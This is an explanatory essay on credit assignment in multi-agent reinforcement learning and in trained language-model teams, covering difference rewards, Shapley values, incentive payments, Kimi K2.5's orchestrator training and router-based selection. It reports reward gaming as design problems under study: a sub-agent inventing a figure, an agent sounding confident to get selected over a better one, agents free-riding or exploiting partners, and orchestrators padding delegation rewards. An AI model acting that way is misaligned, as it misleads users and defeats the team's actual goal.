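A's averages are correct for a partner that chooses at random, and if B always did so, bottom would be A's best action. A's mistake is to treat B as fixed, when B would have learned to choose top if A had chosen it often enough. The mistake is hard to correct once both agents have settled on middle. If B divides its choices between top and middle, top is A's best action only when B chooses it more than 77% of the time, and the agents would have to go through many payoffs of −30 to reach that threshold.

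Seeing all the payoffs doesn't solve the problem. Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners could learn that a payoff of 11 was available, but they still weighted each payoff by how often their partner had chosen the corresponding action. They did only slightly better than independent learners.

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a similar result for a common modern design. Each agent has a policy and learns from a *critic*, a second program that estimates how good an action was. A centralised critic sees every agent's observations and actions during training. If the critics are accurate, a centralised critic gives each agent the same update on average as a separate critic that sees only that agent's observations and actions. In the climbing game, with either kind of critic, both agents ended up choosing bottom, for a payoff of 5, while a single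 controller that chose both actions always found the payoff of 11. The agents with critics didn't move on to the payoff of 7, perhaps because they had almost stopped trying middle by then.

A more successful remedy is to make the agents optimistic, so that each judges an action by the payoff it would give if the partner responded in the best possible way. For A, top is worth 11, middle 7 and bottom 6, so it chooses top, and B does the same. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) shows that a method with an optimistic update reaches 11, while the same method without it stops at a lower payoff.

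An optimistic agent treats its partner as a contributor who will respond, so it does badly when the partner won't. If B is fixed at middle, A gets −30 each time it tries top. Optimistic agents can also fail when two combinations are equally good. Claus and Boutilier tested a game in which two combinations pay 10, a mixture of the two pays −10, and a safe choice pays 2. Purely optimistic agents did badly because they couldn't coordinate on one of the two best combinations. Agents that combined optimism with a record of their partner's choices reached 10 every time.

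### Arguments for independent learning

When there are many agents, learning independently is much simpler than learning the value of every combination of actions. Two agents with three actions each have nine combinations, and ten agents have 59,049, but an independent learner only ever estimates three values. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tried a version of the climbing game with more combinations, and a network that had to learn the value of each one could not do so in the training time available. Independent learners also don't need to see one another's actions, which helps when they belong to different owners.

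Claus and Boutilier argue that in repeated games where everyone receives the same payoff, both independent learners and joint-action learners almost certainly reach an equilibrium if they reduce their exploration over time in the right way, though it may not be the best equilibrium. When the only task was to match the partner's choice, independent learners coordinated nearly as fast as joint-action learners.

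Separate critics can also give a steadier signal. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* has an example in which two agents make breakfast. Cereal with milk earns a reward of 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If the partner picks the drink at random, a separate critic values cereal at 1.5 every time. A centralised critic values it at 3 or 0, depending on the drink, so the agent's updates vary more even though the average is the same. But the centralised critic's estimates are easier to learn, because they don't depend on what the partner usually does.

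Evidence from larger tasks is favourable but limited. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) compared independent learners with methods that train agents jointly. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues re-ran parts of this comparison in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (2023) and report that most of the algorithms performed about equally well on two of the most popular sets of tasks. However, they suspect that some of the methods were overfitted to those tasks. Equal scores on such tasks don't show that independent learners would cope with a payoff of −30.

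Recent work still treats the problem as unsolved. *QSIM* (2026) uses the climbing game to test new methods, and says that many algorithms fail to stabilise at 11 or get stuck at safer payoffs. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the difficulty with a graph that has an arrow from B's decision to A's if nobody can work out A's best rule without knowing B's. In the climbing game the arrows run both ways, so neither rule can be worked out first. The paper concludes that agents that look for their rules separately may end up with rules that don't match, and that training them together can avoid this.

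This is compatible with Claus and Boutilier's result, because independent learners can settle on a payoff of 7 and still miss the payoff of 11. A designer should be most careful with independent learning when an action earns a high reward only if others take it too, and a penalty otherwise. The climbing game was built to have this property, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

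### Difference rewards

Another problem for agents that share one reward is that none of them can tell how much of it they caused. Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020), in *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing*, trained routers to divide internet traffic so that the busiest link carried as little as possible. Routers can free-ride when their reward is based on the whole network, and can become selfish when it is based only on their own links.

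On the simplest network, training converged in 30% of runs with the shared reward and 50% with the local one. It converged in 90% with the best combination, which started with both rewards and gradually phased out the local one. Mao and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. They did ten runs per reward, so the gap between 30% and 50% is only two runs.

A *difference reward* gives each agent only its own part of the team's result. Let G be the team's result, aᵢ the action that agent i took and cᵢ a default action, such as doing nothing. Agent i's reward is

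Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, others' actions) − G(cᵢ, others' actions)

If the default is the same as being absent, this is the agent's marginal contribution. Now suppose that agent i considers a different action, a′ᵢ, while the others' actions stay the same. The default term doesn't change, so it cancels:

Dᵢ(a′ᵢ) − Dᵢ(aᵢ) = G(a′ᵢ, others' actions) − G(aᵢ, others' actions)

Any change of action that raises the agent's difference reward therefore raises the team's result by the same amount. VCG payments work similarly, because part of what each company receives doesn't depend on its own report.

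A difference reward gives a clearer signal than a shared reward. Suppose ten robots deliver parcels, and nine of them together deliver between 80 and 100 an hour, depending on luck. If the tenth improves from 10 parcels an hour to 12, the change is hard to see in the total, but that robot's difference reward rises from 10 to 12.

The default can greatly affect how much credit the agent seems to deserve, though it doesn't affect which action is best for the agent. When both agents choose middle in the climbing game, A's difference reward is 7 − 6 = 1 if the default is bottom and 7 − (−30) = 37 if it is top. Mahjoub and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of stand-ins for a missing agent, in which doing nothing matched Shapley values more closely than acting at random or copying another agent's action.

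They use this default to measure each agent's importance by averaging its difference reward over the time steps in a test. With ten agents, an exact Shapley calculation needs a value for each of the 1,023 possible groups, while the average difference reward needs only one extra copy of the environment per agent. The correlation between the two measures was about 0.98 or higher in several of their tests. They also found that one algorithm's agents contributed more equally than another's in a foraging game, which may explain why the first algorithm did better there.

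In 2018, Foerster and colleagues used a similar idea in COMA (*counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients*). COMA subtracts the average value of the agent's possible actions, weighted by how often its policy would choose each, instead of the value of a single default action. The other agents' actions are held fixed. If both agents in the climbing game choose at random and happen to pick top, A's signal is 11 − (−6.3) = 17.3. But A's signal for top is −24.3 when B picks middle and −1.7 when B picks bottom, so A's average signal is −2.9 for top, compared with +7.1 for bottom. The subtraction makes the signal less noisy, but A still learns to choose bottom.

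### When the others would have responded

A difference reward holds the other agents' actions fixed, so it can be badly wrong about what would happen without an agent.

Suppose robot A clears a blocked aisle, which is worth 10 an hour, while robot B waits nearby. If A stopped, B would clear the aisle. A's difference reward is still 10 an hour, because it is calculated as if B would keep waiting. A warehouse that paid 5 an hour to keep A would be paying for work B would have done anyway.

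The opposite can happen to an agent that contributes by influencing others. Suppose robot C signals that an aisle is blocked, and the other robots go round it. If the calculation replaces the signal with silence but keeps the others on their new routes, the result is the same, so C's difference reward is zero, even though the others would have driven into the blockage without the signal. If sending the signal takes any effort, C will learn to stop sending it.

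Mahjoub and colleagues' measure is especially likely to miss such effects, because it compares rewards within a single time step. One of their environments is a warehouse that gives a reward only when a robot delivers a shelf, so an action that helps another robot deliver ten steps later gets no credit at the time.

The proof that difference rewards preserve the team's objective has the same limit. If both agents in the climbing game are playing middle and the default action is bottom, A's difference reward for trying top is −30 − 6 = −36. This signal is correct if B stays at middle, but if B would learn to follow A to top, it discourages the only move that leads to a payoff of 11.

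### Learning to pay another learner

An agent could instead try to change what the others learn. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*, even when the agents want to cooperate. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) let each agent reward the others and gave it a way to work out what its rewards achieve.

They tested it in a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, each agent can stay where it is, go to a lever or go to a door. An agent that reaches the door gets a reward of 10 and ends the game, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls the lever, and the agent that pulls it loses 1. An agent that goes to the door when nobody pulls the lever also loses 1. The highest combined reward is therefore 10 − 1 = 9. Neither agent has a reason to pull the lever unless the other rewards it for doing so. If one agent gives the other 2 for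 pulling the lever, the first ends up with 8 and the second with 1.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has difficulty discovering the value of paying another agent, even when "pay the other agent" is on the list of possible actions. It adds up rewards within one game, but the other agent needs many games to learn to pull the lever. In each of the early games, paying reduces the payer's reward and brings no benefit.

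Yang and colleagues' method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), keeps the payment rule separate from the agent's other actions. Its training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play a game, and each receives its own rewards plus any payments from the others.
2. Each recipient updates its policy to get more of this total.
3. The agents play again with their updated policies.
4. Each payer adjusts its payment rule to increase its own reward in the new game, minus a charge for what it paid in the old one.

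Let η stand for the settings of the payment rule, θ for the recipient's policy before its update and θ̂ for the policy afterwards. The recipient's update is

θ̂ = θ + β × (direction that raises its rewards plus payments)

where β is its learning rate. The payer then uses the chain rule from calculus:

effect of η on payer's reward = (effect of η on θ̂) × (effect of θ̂ on payer's reward)

The left-hand factor measures how the payment changes what the recipient learns, and the right-hand factor measures how much that change is worth to the payer. With several recipients, the payer adds up the products, one for each recipient.

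If the recipient is frozen and can't learn, β is zero in the formula, so payments have no effect on θ̂. Only the charge for paying is left, which should push the payments towards zero. But Yang and colleagues also tested a decentralised version in which the payer can't see the recipient's actual update and calculates an imaginary one. If that payer wrongly assumed that a frozen agent was learning, it could keep paying even though the payments had no effect.

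The prisoner's dilemma shows how large a payment has to be. In Yang and colleagues' version, two agents lose 1 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, it loses 3 and the other loses nothing. Defecting therefore always saves an agent 1 and costs its partner 2. If the partner pays c for cooperation and d for defection, the agent's probability of cooperating changes in proportion to

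c − d − 1

If defection earns no payment, paying 0.5 for cooperation only slows the agent's drift towards defecting, while paying 1.5 reverses it. Each agent gains 2 when the other cooperates, so its payment rule keeps raising the payment for cooperation and lowering the payment for defection. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents end up cooperating, but the proof ignores the cost of the payments.

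### Results with and without learned payments

Yang and colleagues ran Escape Room 20 times with each method. Ordinary learners never found the cooperative solution. They either stayed where they were or went for the door, and their total was negative. When ordinary learners were given an action for rewarding other agents, they sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs. The researchers added the same kind of action to LOLA, an earlier opponent-shaping method in which an agent influences how others learn through its own actions, and its results also varied widely. LIO agents came close to the best total of 9, and to the best total of 8 in a three-player version where two agents must pull the lever for the third to leave. The decentralised version of LIO also solved both games, but more slowly.

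LIO agents also played Cleanup, a harder game in which apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river. One agent learned to clean while the other picked apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected almost as many apples as agents trained centrally to maximise the total.

The payment rule didn't stay accurate, however. Earlier in training, the apple picker paid much more for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 games, it also paid for misses. Yang and colleagues suggest that its partner had become so reliable that there were too few misses to train the rule to distinguish them from successes. In Escape Room, the agents still tried other actions more often, and the payments stayed accurate.

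An agent that shapes others can also exploit them. In another version of Escape Room, only a LIO agent could use the door and only an ordinary learner could pull the lever. Their total reward came close to 9, but the ordinary learner averaged less than zero even after counting the incentives it received, and it could have had zero by staying still. It had learned to pull the lever from the early incentives, and as it explored less, it often kept pulling even when the incentive no longer offset the penalty. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the ordinary learner cooperated and the LIO agent defected. Their joint loss was about 3, compared with 2 for two LIO agents.

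LIO also depends heavily on the penalty for giving rewards. If the penalty is too high, the rewards fall to zero before any agent has learned from them, and if there is no penalty, the agent may reward behavior that isn't useful. The method looks only one learning step ahead and doesn't allow recipients to refuse a reward.

In Liu and colleagues' more recent approach, the designer gives extra guidance to one agent and relies on the rest to adapt, so not every agent has to shape the others. For example, it might be impossible to instruct every self-driving car at a junction, but if one yields at the right moment, the others can coordinate around it. In Liu and colleagues' graph, guiding one agent removes the loop, because the others can learn their rules once the guided agent's rule is known. They tested the method in the card game Hanabi and in simulated movement tasks.

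Their theory covers choosing between equilibria that are equally good for the team's main task, but the climbing game shows why guiding one agent might also help the team reach a better equilibrium. If the designer keeps B at top, A's payoffes become 11, −30 and 0, and even an independent learner will learn to play top. B then has no reason to leave when the guidance ends. This works only if A is still learning. If A is fixed at middle, guiding B to top gives them −30 every time.

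### Separating other agents' responses from the rest of an effect

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how much of an action's effect depends on how other agents respond to it. The paper illustrates the method with a simulated patient who has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI system recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician accepts it or chooses another.

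In one simulated case, the treatment failed. At step 10, the clinician had accepted the AI's recommendation, which included mechanical ventilation. Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate that if the clinician had instead used vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. Part of that improvement would have come directly from the patient's changed condition, and the rest from the clinician and the AI making different decisions later. To separate the two effects, the researchers add an impossible case in which the patient gets ventilation at step 10 but the later decisions are the ones that would have followed vasopressors.

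| Treatment at step 10 | Later decisions | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | As they happened | 0 |
| Ventilation | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.374 |
| Vasopressors | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.82 |

The changed decisions account for 0.374 of the total effect of 0.82, and the patient's response to the treatment accounts for the other 0.446.

The two parts wouldn't always add up to the whole if the second were measured in a more obvious way, by changing the treatment and keeping the later decisions as they were, as in a difference reward. That's because a treatment may work better when the later decisions suit it. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the agents' responses before the change in treatment, just as fixing a contributor puts it first in the order when calculating Shapley values. Counting the treatment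 first could divide the whole differently.

They use the Shapley value to divide the 0.374 between the two decision-makers, with about 0.22 going to the AI's later decisions and 0.16 to the clinician's. They suggest using these figures to assign blame. A clinician should perhaps have foreseen how the patient would react, but not how an unfamiliar AI would. On that view, the clinician would get 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10.

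The researchers then applied the method to 8,728 alternative actions that would probably have turned failures into successes. The simulated clinician's share of the part attributed to the agents shrank as the clinician's trust in the AI increased, and reached zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation.

These figures rely on strong assumptions. Records of what happened can't show what would have happened otherwise, so Triantafyllou and colleagues have to assume a particular relationship between chance events and outcomes. The clinician and the AI also follow fixed policies, so the 0.374 measures how their decisions would have changed with the patient's condition. A designer would need a separate test to find out whether a reward would change those policies.

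A zero share can be misleading too. In another of their experiments, a language model called the Planner gives instructions to two robots in a simulated grid. The researchers made one robot pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the Planner responded by telling it to take the object to the green delivery point. The method gave that robot all the credit for the effect that passed through the agents and the Planner none, because the Planner's instructions don't directly change anything in the grid. The other robot also got zero, but it hadn't responded at all. A designer who paid by these shares would treat the Planner and the second robot alike, although only the Planner had helped the green object reach the right place.

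## Language-model teams in which only some members are trained

A company that trains a team of language models knows which members will respond to rewards, because it decides which ones to update. An updated model responds to the reward rule through training, even if it never reasons about the reward.

A frozen agent doesn't respond to rewards, but it still reacts to instructions. If another model's instructions call for three sources instead of one, the frozen agent will probably look for three. Changing the reward can therefore change a frozen agent's work by changing the instructions that the trained models send it.

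### Training only the orchestrator

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI, describes a language model that can divide up a long task. One copy of the model, the *orchestrator*, creates *sub-agents*, gives each one part of the task and combines their results. To find the opening hours of 200 museums, for example, the orchestrator could create 20 sub-agents that work in parallel, each looking up ten museums.

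During training, Moonshot updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are saved earlier versions of the model. The orchestrator receives their findings as observations, much like a web page it has opened. Training doesn't reward or penalise the steps the sub-agents took.

Moonshot gives two reasons for this. One is that the final result is a poor guide to what each sub-agent did. Suppose a user asks which of three bridges is the longest, and the orchestrator sends one sub-agent to look up each. Two of them correctly report 1,200 and 900 metres. The third can't find its bridge, which is 600 metres long, and makes up a figure of 400 metres. The orchestrator still names the right bridge, so training all the models on the final answer would reward the third sub-agent for making up a number. If all three had reported correctly but the orchestrator had misread a figure and named the wrong bridge,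 the same training would penalise the sub-agents for the orchestrator's mistake.

Freezing the sub-agents keeps them from learning these wrong lessons, but the orchestrator can still learn some. In the bridge example, it gets the full reward even though one of its instructions led to a made-up number. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that the reward may not show whether creating a particular sub-agent helped.

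The other reason for freezing the sub-agents is stability. A frozen sub-agent keeps producing the same range of results from a given instruction. If the sub-agents were learning too, those results would shift as training went on, and the orchestrator would face the non-stationarity that independent learners create for one another. Moonshot does change the sub-agents during training, however, starting with small ones to make training more efficient and later moving to larger ones.

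### Rewarding delegation

An orchestrator that is still bad at delegating may get better results by doing everything itself. It then delegates less, gets no practice and never finds out how well a team could do. Moonshot calls this *serial collapse*. To prevent it, the reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (reward for creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of sub-tasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

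The first part encourages the orchestrator to try delegating. By itself, it would also encourage the orchestrator to create dozens of sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards it for sub-tasks that the sub-agents complete. An orchestrator could still exploit this by handing out trivial tasks. Moonshot therefore gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the final result.

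Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ both start at 0.2. At first, the orchestrator succeeds 50% of the time when it works alone and 30% of the time when it delegates, and its sub-agents finish 80% of their tasks. If it gets the full reward for creating sub-agents, delegating earns it 0.2 + 0.16 + 0.3 = 0.66 on average, compared with 0.5 for working alone, so it keeps delegating. After the extra rewards end, it will continue to delegate if practice has raised its success rate with sub-agents to 70%, but it should go back to working alone if that rate never rose above 40%.

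Moonshot also limits how long the team can take, using a measure called *critical steps*. Work goes in stages, and in each stage the orchestrator acts and may start a group of sub-agents that run at the same time. The stage lasts as long as the slowest of them:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

If the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which then take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 critical steps. Splitting the 30-step job into two 15-step jobs reduces the count to 16. Adding a sub-agent helps only if it shortens the slowest part of the work.

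But the measure doesn't count total work. If the orchestrator added ten sub-agents that took 15 steps each, the models would do 150 more steps of work, and the stage would still count as 16 critical steps. A user who pays for computing might prefer a slower team that does less work.

The training tasks also favour delegation. Many involve searching many separate sources or reading very long documents, which a single agent would struggle to finish within the step limits. The instructions don't tell the orchestrator to use sub-agents, so it has to discover that delegation works.

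### Results and missing comparisons

The team, which Moonshot calls Agent Swarm, did better than a single Kimi K2.5 agent on all three tests that Moonshot reports.

| | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (research questions that take many steps) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, Agent Swarm also reached a given level of accuracy 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and it saved the most time at the highest level of accuracy. According to Kimi's announcement of the model, a team can have up to 100 sub-agents and make up to 1,500 tool calls, such as web searches. Zhang says the next version, K2.6, raised these limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps.

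The size of the gain on BrowseComp depends on which single agent Agent Swarm is compared with. A long search fills a model's context window, the text it can work with at once, while each sub-agent starts with an empty one. When Moonshot let the single agent discard its history, its score rose from 60.6% to 74.9%. Agent Swarm leads this version by only 3.5 percentage points, so much of the original gap may come from better use of the context window. Moonshot designed its own test to include tasks that suit parallel work, so one would expect a large gain there.

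These comparisons also don't show how much the training contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison with an untrained orchestrator using the same sub-agents. *Kimi K2.5* describes the training method but doesn't give the values of λ₁ and λ₂, the formula for the delegation reward or the sizes of the sub-agents, so other researchers would have to guess them to repeat the experiment.

The results also don't show what happens when someone replaces the frozen sub-agents. The orchestrator has learned what to ask of particular models, and its instructions may not suit others. Suppose the old sub-agents usually gave up after ten searches, so the orchestrator learned to hand out very small tasks. It would keep handing out small tasks to new sub-agents that could manage fifty searches, wasting most of their ability.

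Replacing the sub-agents could also make the team less reliable. If the old sub-agents wrote "not found" when a search failed, the orchestrator may have learned to accept any number it received without checking it. New sub-agents that sometimes guessed would then introduce errors that the orchestrator had not learned to catch, even if they were more accurate on average. Moonshot moved from small to larger sub-agents during training, which gave the orchestrator time to adjust. It would not have that time if a customer swapped the sub-agents after training.

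### Training every member

Other researchers train all the members of a team together, and they have found both of the problems that Moonshot wanted to avoid. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, studied the instability. They started from a common training method called GRPO (*group relative policy optimisation*), in which a team attempts the same task several times and training compares the attempts:

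signal = (reward for this attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Every agent that took part in an attempt gets the attempt's signal. This can go wrong if the agents take part in different attempts. Suppose a team makes eight attempts, of which seven succeed (reward 1) and one fails (reward 0). The average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each success has a signal of +0.38 and the failure has a signal of −2.65. If the team called its search agent once in a successful attempt and once in the failed one, that agent gets a small positive signal and a much larger negative one.

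Feng, Zheng and colleagues show that the average squared size of an agent's update grows roughly in proportion to

[σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²] / σ²

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation over all attempts, and μₖ and σₖ are the same statistics over agent k's own turns. For the search agent, this comes to (0.25 + 0.14) / 0.11, or about 3.6. The mismatch can cause sudden large updates that undo what the agent has learned.

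Their remedy is to compare each agent only with its own record. The search agent's average and standard deviation are then both 0.5, so its signals are +1 and −1, and the expression above always equals 1.

The experiment used a team that answers questions by searching. A verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence, a search agent looks for it, and an answer agent writes the reply. The agents were either one model with three sets of instructions or three separately trained models. The table gives their average accuracy.

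| | Single agent | Team, shared average | Team, own averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model, shared | 32.5% | 34.8% | 36.7% |
| 3-billion-parameter models, separate | 32.5% | 34.5% | 36.9% |
| 7-billion-parameter model, shared | 42.1% | 41.5% | 42.5% |
| 7-billion-parameter models, separate | 42.1% | 28.0% | 43.8% |

The team that scored 28.0% had learned to stop calling its search agent, which Feng, Zheng and colleagues attribute to the unstable updates. That score also accounts for most of the 15.2% average improvement (relative to the original scores) that they report for search. In the other three set-ups, the gain was between about 1 and 2.4 percentage points. On maths problems, where no team collapsed like this, it was between about 2 and 4.5 points.

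These results weaken the argument for freezing sub-agents to keep training stable, since a simple change to the formula removed most of the sudden large updates. But the change doesn't address Moonshot's other reason for freezing them, because the sub-agent that made up a bridge's length would still get a positive signal when the final answer was right. Feng, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that assigning credit between agents remains a problem.

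### Lazy agents

Joint training can also leave one member doing almost nothing. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, an existing system in which two agents take turns to solve a maths problem. One plans and checks progress, and the other does the detailed reasoning. Both are the same model with different instructions, and every turn gets the same credit for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often left its turn blank or just summarised what the planner had written.

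To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's access to one turn and recorded how much its predictions for the next turn changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but during training the planner's influence grew and the reasoning agent's fell almost to zero. The team solved 75.0% of a standard set of maths problems before training and 74.4% afterwards. Instructions that discouraged trivial responses raised the trained team's score to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

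The model doesn't spare itself any effort by leaving a turn blank, although this looks like free-riding. Zhang, Li and colleagues trace the problem to the training formula, which divides each attempt's signal by its number of turns. Suppose two attempts reach the right answer with a signal of 1, one in two turns and the other in four. Each turn gets 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/4 in the long one, so training reinforces the short attempt's choices twice as strongly. Early in training, attempts with blank or copied turns tended to be shorter, so training favoured them.

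Zhang, Li and colleagues' formula divides by the number of turns, so short attempts get a larger reward when they succeed but also a larger penalty when they fail. They state that the penalty is smaller for short attempts, which contradicts the formula.

Their remedy has three parts:

- They stop dividing by the number of turns.
- They add a signal based on each turn's influence on the next one, averaged over similar turns in other attempts. They compare this to a Shapley value, though it doesn't consider every group of contributors.
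- They let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. It earns a reward if hiding that work makes a correct final answer more likely, or a wrong one less likely.

Across seven sets of maths problems, a team based on a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.4% accuracy with these changes, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single trained agent. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the averages were 62.5%, 57.2% and 58.1% respectively. The researchers also removed each change in turn from the smaller team. On one of the harder sets, accuracy fell from 52.3% to 47.9% with the old division, 45.3% without the influence signal and 50.6% without restarts.

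However, an agent can strongly influence its partner's next turn without contributing anything useful, for example by confidently misleading it. The remedy also includes the reward for the final answer, which should discourage this, but rewarding influence alone would reward any change in the partner's behaviour, good or bad.

### Rewarding only the selected agent

In some teams, each agent writes an answer separately, and a program called a *router* picks one to use. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that rewarding only the agent whose answer the router picks can train agents to work against the team. This way of rewarding agents might seem fair because the others had no effect on the result.

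Suppose agent A is right 60% of the time and agent B 90%. The router picks A's answer 20% of the time if A writes plainly and 80% if A sounds confident. A's tone doesn't affect whether its answer is right.

| A's tone | Team's accuracy | A's average reward if only the selected agent is paid | A's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 90% = 84% | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.84 − 0.90 = −0.06 |
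| Confident | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66% | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.66 − 0.90 = −0.24 |

If only the selected agent is rewarded, A learns to sound confident, which raises its own reward by 0.36 and lowers the team's by 0.18. B's average reward falls from 0.72 to 0.18, a loss of 0.54 that equals A's gain plus the team's loss. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that, in general, an agent trained this way also gets credit for the reward it takes from its competitors. The bias disappears if the router ignores what the agents write, because an agent then can't affect whether it is selected.

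The last column shows A's contribution, the team's accuracy minus what B would achieve alone. When A writes plainly, both this contribution and the team's accuracy are higher by 0.18. Rewarding every agent for the team's result would also teach A to write plainly.

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the same holds for a family of *contribution signals*, each of which is the team's reward minus a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own answer. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update, much as the default term cancels out of a difference reward. So on average, contribution signals push an agent in the same direction as the shared reward does. This direction is called the system's *gradient*. The signals differ only in noise, which is how much the updates vary by chance.

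The evidence that this bias causes harm in practice is limited. Ben-Gal and Tong simulated eight small systems in which they could calculate every update exactly. In all eight, agents did worse when only the selected agent was rewarded than when all of them shared the reward. When the researchers looked for the bias in their language models, they couldn't distinguish it from chance.

### Removal and Shapley values

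Researchers have developed several ways to estimate what each model contributed to a team's result. CCPO compares the result with what it would have been without that model. SHARP, from *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), uses Shapley values.

Ben-Gal and Tong's analysis shows that removing one agent from the full team gives a valid training signal, but removing several at once may not. A Shapley value based on removal includes comparisons in which several agents are missing. Suppose the router always picks B. A's Shapley value is still positive whenever A's answer is right, because A would have succeeded on its own. That may be reasonable as credit, but using it as a reward trains A to improve answers that the team never uses.

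The problem goes away if the calculation averages over what the missing agents usually do instead of removing them. Every comparison is then a valid signal, and so is the Shapley value, which averages these comparisons. This also works for a team that would stop functioning without one of its members, such as a planner.

A valid signal can still be too noisy to be useful. Ben-Gal and Tong studied teams of three language models that solved school maths problems. They measured noise as the average squared size of an agent's update, scaled so that the shared reward scored 1. An exact contribution signal scored 0.37, but calculating it required grading every answer, including those the router hadn't picked. When they estimated the same contribution from the picked answers alone, the noise was 1.90 early in training and 15.4 later.

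The estimate was so noisy because it divides by the probability that the router picked each agent. If an agent had only a 1% chance of being picked, the correction for its answer is multiplied by 100 when the router does pick it. The researchers designed a version without this division, which had a noise level of 0.73. But in training, teams of three still didn't learn better from this version than from the shared reward. Accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points with the new version and 4.6 with the shared reward, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

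### The nine-agent experiment

Ben-Gal and Tong expected contribution signals to help more in larger teams. If a router picks at random among nine agents, the team uses a particular agent's answer only one time in nine, so the shared reward mostly reflects chance variation in the other agents' answers.

Each team had three frozen agents and six trained ones, with three identical copies in each of two roles. In each role, one copy learned from the shared reward, one was rewarded only when the router picked it, and one learned from an estimate of its own contribution. All the copies were in the same team, so the team's good or bad luck affected them equally. The researchers committed to their predictions before training 21 teams at five learning rates, which set how far each update moves a model.

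The table shows how much the agents' accuracy changed, in percentage points. The brackets give the number of copies that collapsed, meaning their accuracy ended more than 5 points below where it started.

| Learning rate | Shared reward | Only when selected | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 (0 of 10) | +2.1 (0 of 10) | +4.6 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 (0 of 10) | +6.5 (0 of 10) | +4.9 (0 of 10) |
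| 0.00002 | −11.7 (4 of 10) | +2.4 (1 of 10) | +8.3 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 (6 of 6) | −10.9 (3 of 6) | −7.5 (3 of 6) |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 (6 of 6) | −56.0 (6 of 6) | −49.7 (5 of 6) |

At the three lowest rates, which made up the main test, the copy with the contribution signal beat the copy with the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons, which would be very unlikely by chance. The contribution signal worked best at a rate of 0.00002, twice the best rate for the shared reward.

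It beat the copy that was rewarded only when selected in 21 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. But this was a favourable test for rewarding only the selected agent, because the router picked at random. No agent could get selected by sounding confident, so the bias couldn't arise. The experiment therefore shows that less noise can help a large team learn, but not how much harm the bias would do with a router that judges the answers.

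### Comparing frozen and joint training

Neither Moonshot's reasons nor the problems with joint training settle whether an orchestrator's sub-agents should be frozen. That would take a direct comparison. A researcher could start with the same models and tasks and use the same total amount of computing to train three kinds of team:

- The orchestrator learns and the sub-agents stay frozen.
- All the models learn together, each with its own average and a contribution signal.
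- The sub-agents first learn to do their own tasks well, and then stay frozen while the orchestrator learns.

The third team is necessary because joint training could produce better results just by giving the sub-agents more training. If the third team did as well as the second, the sub-agents would need training but wouldn't need to learn alongside the orchestrator. The researcher would also have to repeat each kind of training several times, since some training runs collapse. Replacing the sub-agents in all three teams with a newer model would show which orchestrator performs best after the change.

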